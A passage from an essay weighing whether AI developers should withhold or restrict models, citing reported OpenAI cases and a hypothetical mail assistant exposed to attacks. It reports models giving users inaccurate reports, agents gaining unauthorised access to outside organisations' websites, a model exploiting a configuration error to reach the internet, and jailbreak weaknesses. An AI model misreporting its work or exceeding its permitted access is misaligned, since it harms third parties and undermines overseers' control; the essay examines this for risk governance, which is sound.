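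Those results make the decision hard to judge from outside. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because it gave users inaccurate reports, then released a successor that was also worse than GPT-6 Astra in one aspect of reporting. The later fault may be much milder, and OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring in the meantime. To check this, an outsider would need the minimum scores that OpenAI required and both models' results on the same tests. Shelving GPT-6.1 does show that a large developer will sometimes give up a planned release over test results, even though the public could not see the fault.

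### The case against withholding

A developer that waits can lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for software developers, and it announced that it was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual conference for them. It released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. If customers move to a rival whose product has the same gap, the developer loses revenue and the public is no safer. This is a better argument for rivals to agree on common requirements than for each to ignore the gap, and it fails if the rival's product is safer.

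Withholding also deprives people of the system's benefits. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. During one evaluation, Astra found two previously unknown flaws while attacking V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI began reporting them to the affected software's maintainers. Without such a model, the flaws might have gone unfixed until a criminal found them.

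Restrictions can also reduce this benefit. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work, including defensive security, more than it ultimately wanted. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the default limits again for GPT-6.2 and acknowledged that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security tasks. The limits followed tests in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts against recent flaws in V8 and Chrome, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

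Only a small, separately approved group was to get the version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer cyber requests, but some commentators doubt that the restrictions achieve much. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* claims that GPT-6.2 put on open sale the kind of cyber capabilities that only approved security teams could use two weeks earlier, and that banks must assume attackers now have the same tools. That overstates what ordinary customers receive, since their version refuses more cyber requests. The concern still has some basis, because the new models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. OpenAI adjusted the models' limits for that reason, but anyone who gets past those limits can use the capabilities underneath.

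The argument about defenders supports a restricted release when the danger comes from malicious users and the developer can identify trustworthy ones. It doesn't support releasing an agent that exceeds its authority, because such an agent can cause damage even when its user is a well-meaning security expert. OpenAI therefore had a better case for giving selected defenders Astra's cyber functions than it would have had for giving them GPT-6.1 Astra.

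An ordinary company should also consider what people will do if it withholds a system. Without the mail assistant, some employees may paste customers' emails into a public chatbot, leaving the company with less control over the data and no log of what happened. A drafting assistant with few permissions may be safer than that.

### Risk to people who never agreed to it

The customers whose mail the assistant reads didn't choose it, and most won't know that a model is involved. If a false delivery date halts a customer's production line, the customer bears most of the loss, so a company that counts only its own losses will accept too much risk.

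Suppose that when the assistant can send mail, each successful attack loses customers £150,000 and the company £50,000, and that when it can only draft, the company bears the whole £5,000 loss. If the company counts only its own losses, it would let the assistant send mail as long as the success rate stayed below about 3.3 per cent. If it counts everyone's losses, the limit is 0.77 per cent. When the success rate is between those two figures, the company gains from letting the assistant send mail, even though the decision does more harm than good overall.

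OpenAI's incidents affected people even further removed from the decision. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, and the Journal reports that the United Nations and the Australian government later discovered that OpenAI's agents had gained access to their websites. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

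Many of the publicly known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release, so withholding those models from customers did not protect outsiders. Restricting training protects them more. OpenAI paused training on its most capable models in September, after one used a configuration error to reach the internet, and resumed on 1 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company now intends to train these models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards. Its own test agents had found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still gave them a limited connection.

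People can agree to a risk only if they know about it and can refuse without losing something they need. The company running the mail assistant could tell customers that an AI system reads incoming mail, and offer an address that only people read. It should count customers' losses when deciding whether to deploy, and commit in advance to warning and compensating anyone an attack harms. For people it can't realistically ask, such as a stranger mentioned in a customer's email, the company should set a stricter limit on the harm it will risk than it would for itself.

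Data protection law in the EU and the UK already limits an organisation's freedom to make this decision alone. The organisation must assess any planned use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. If it can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before starting, even if its managers are willing to accept the risk.
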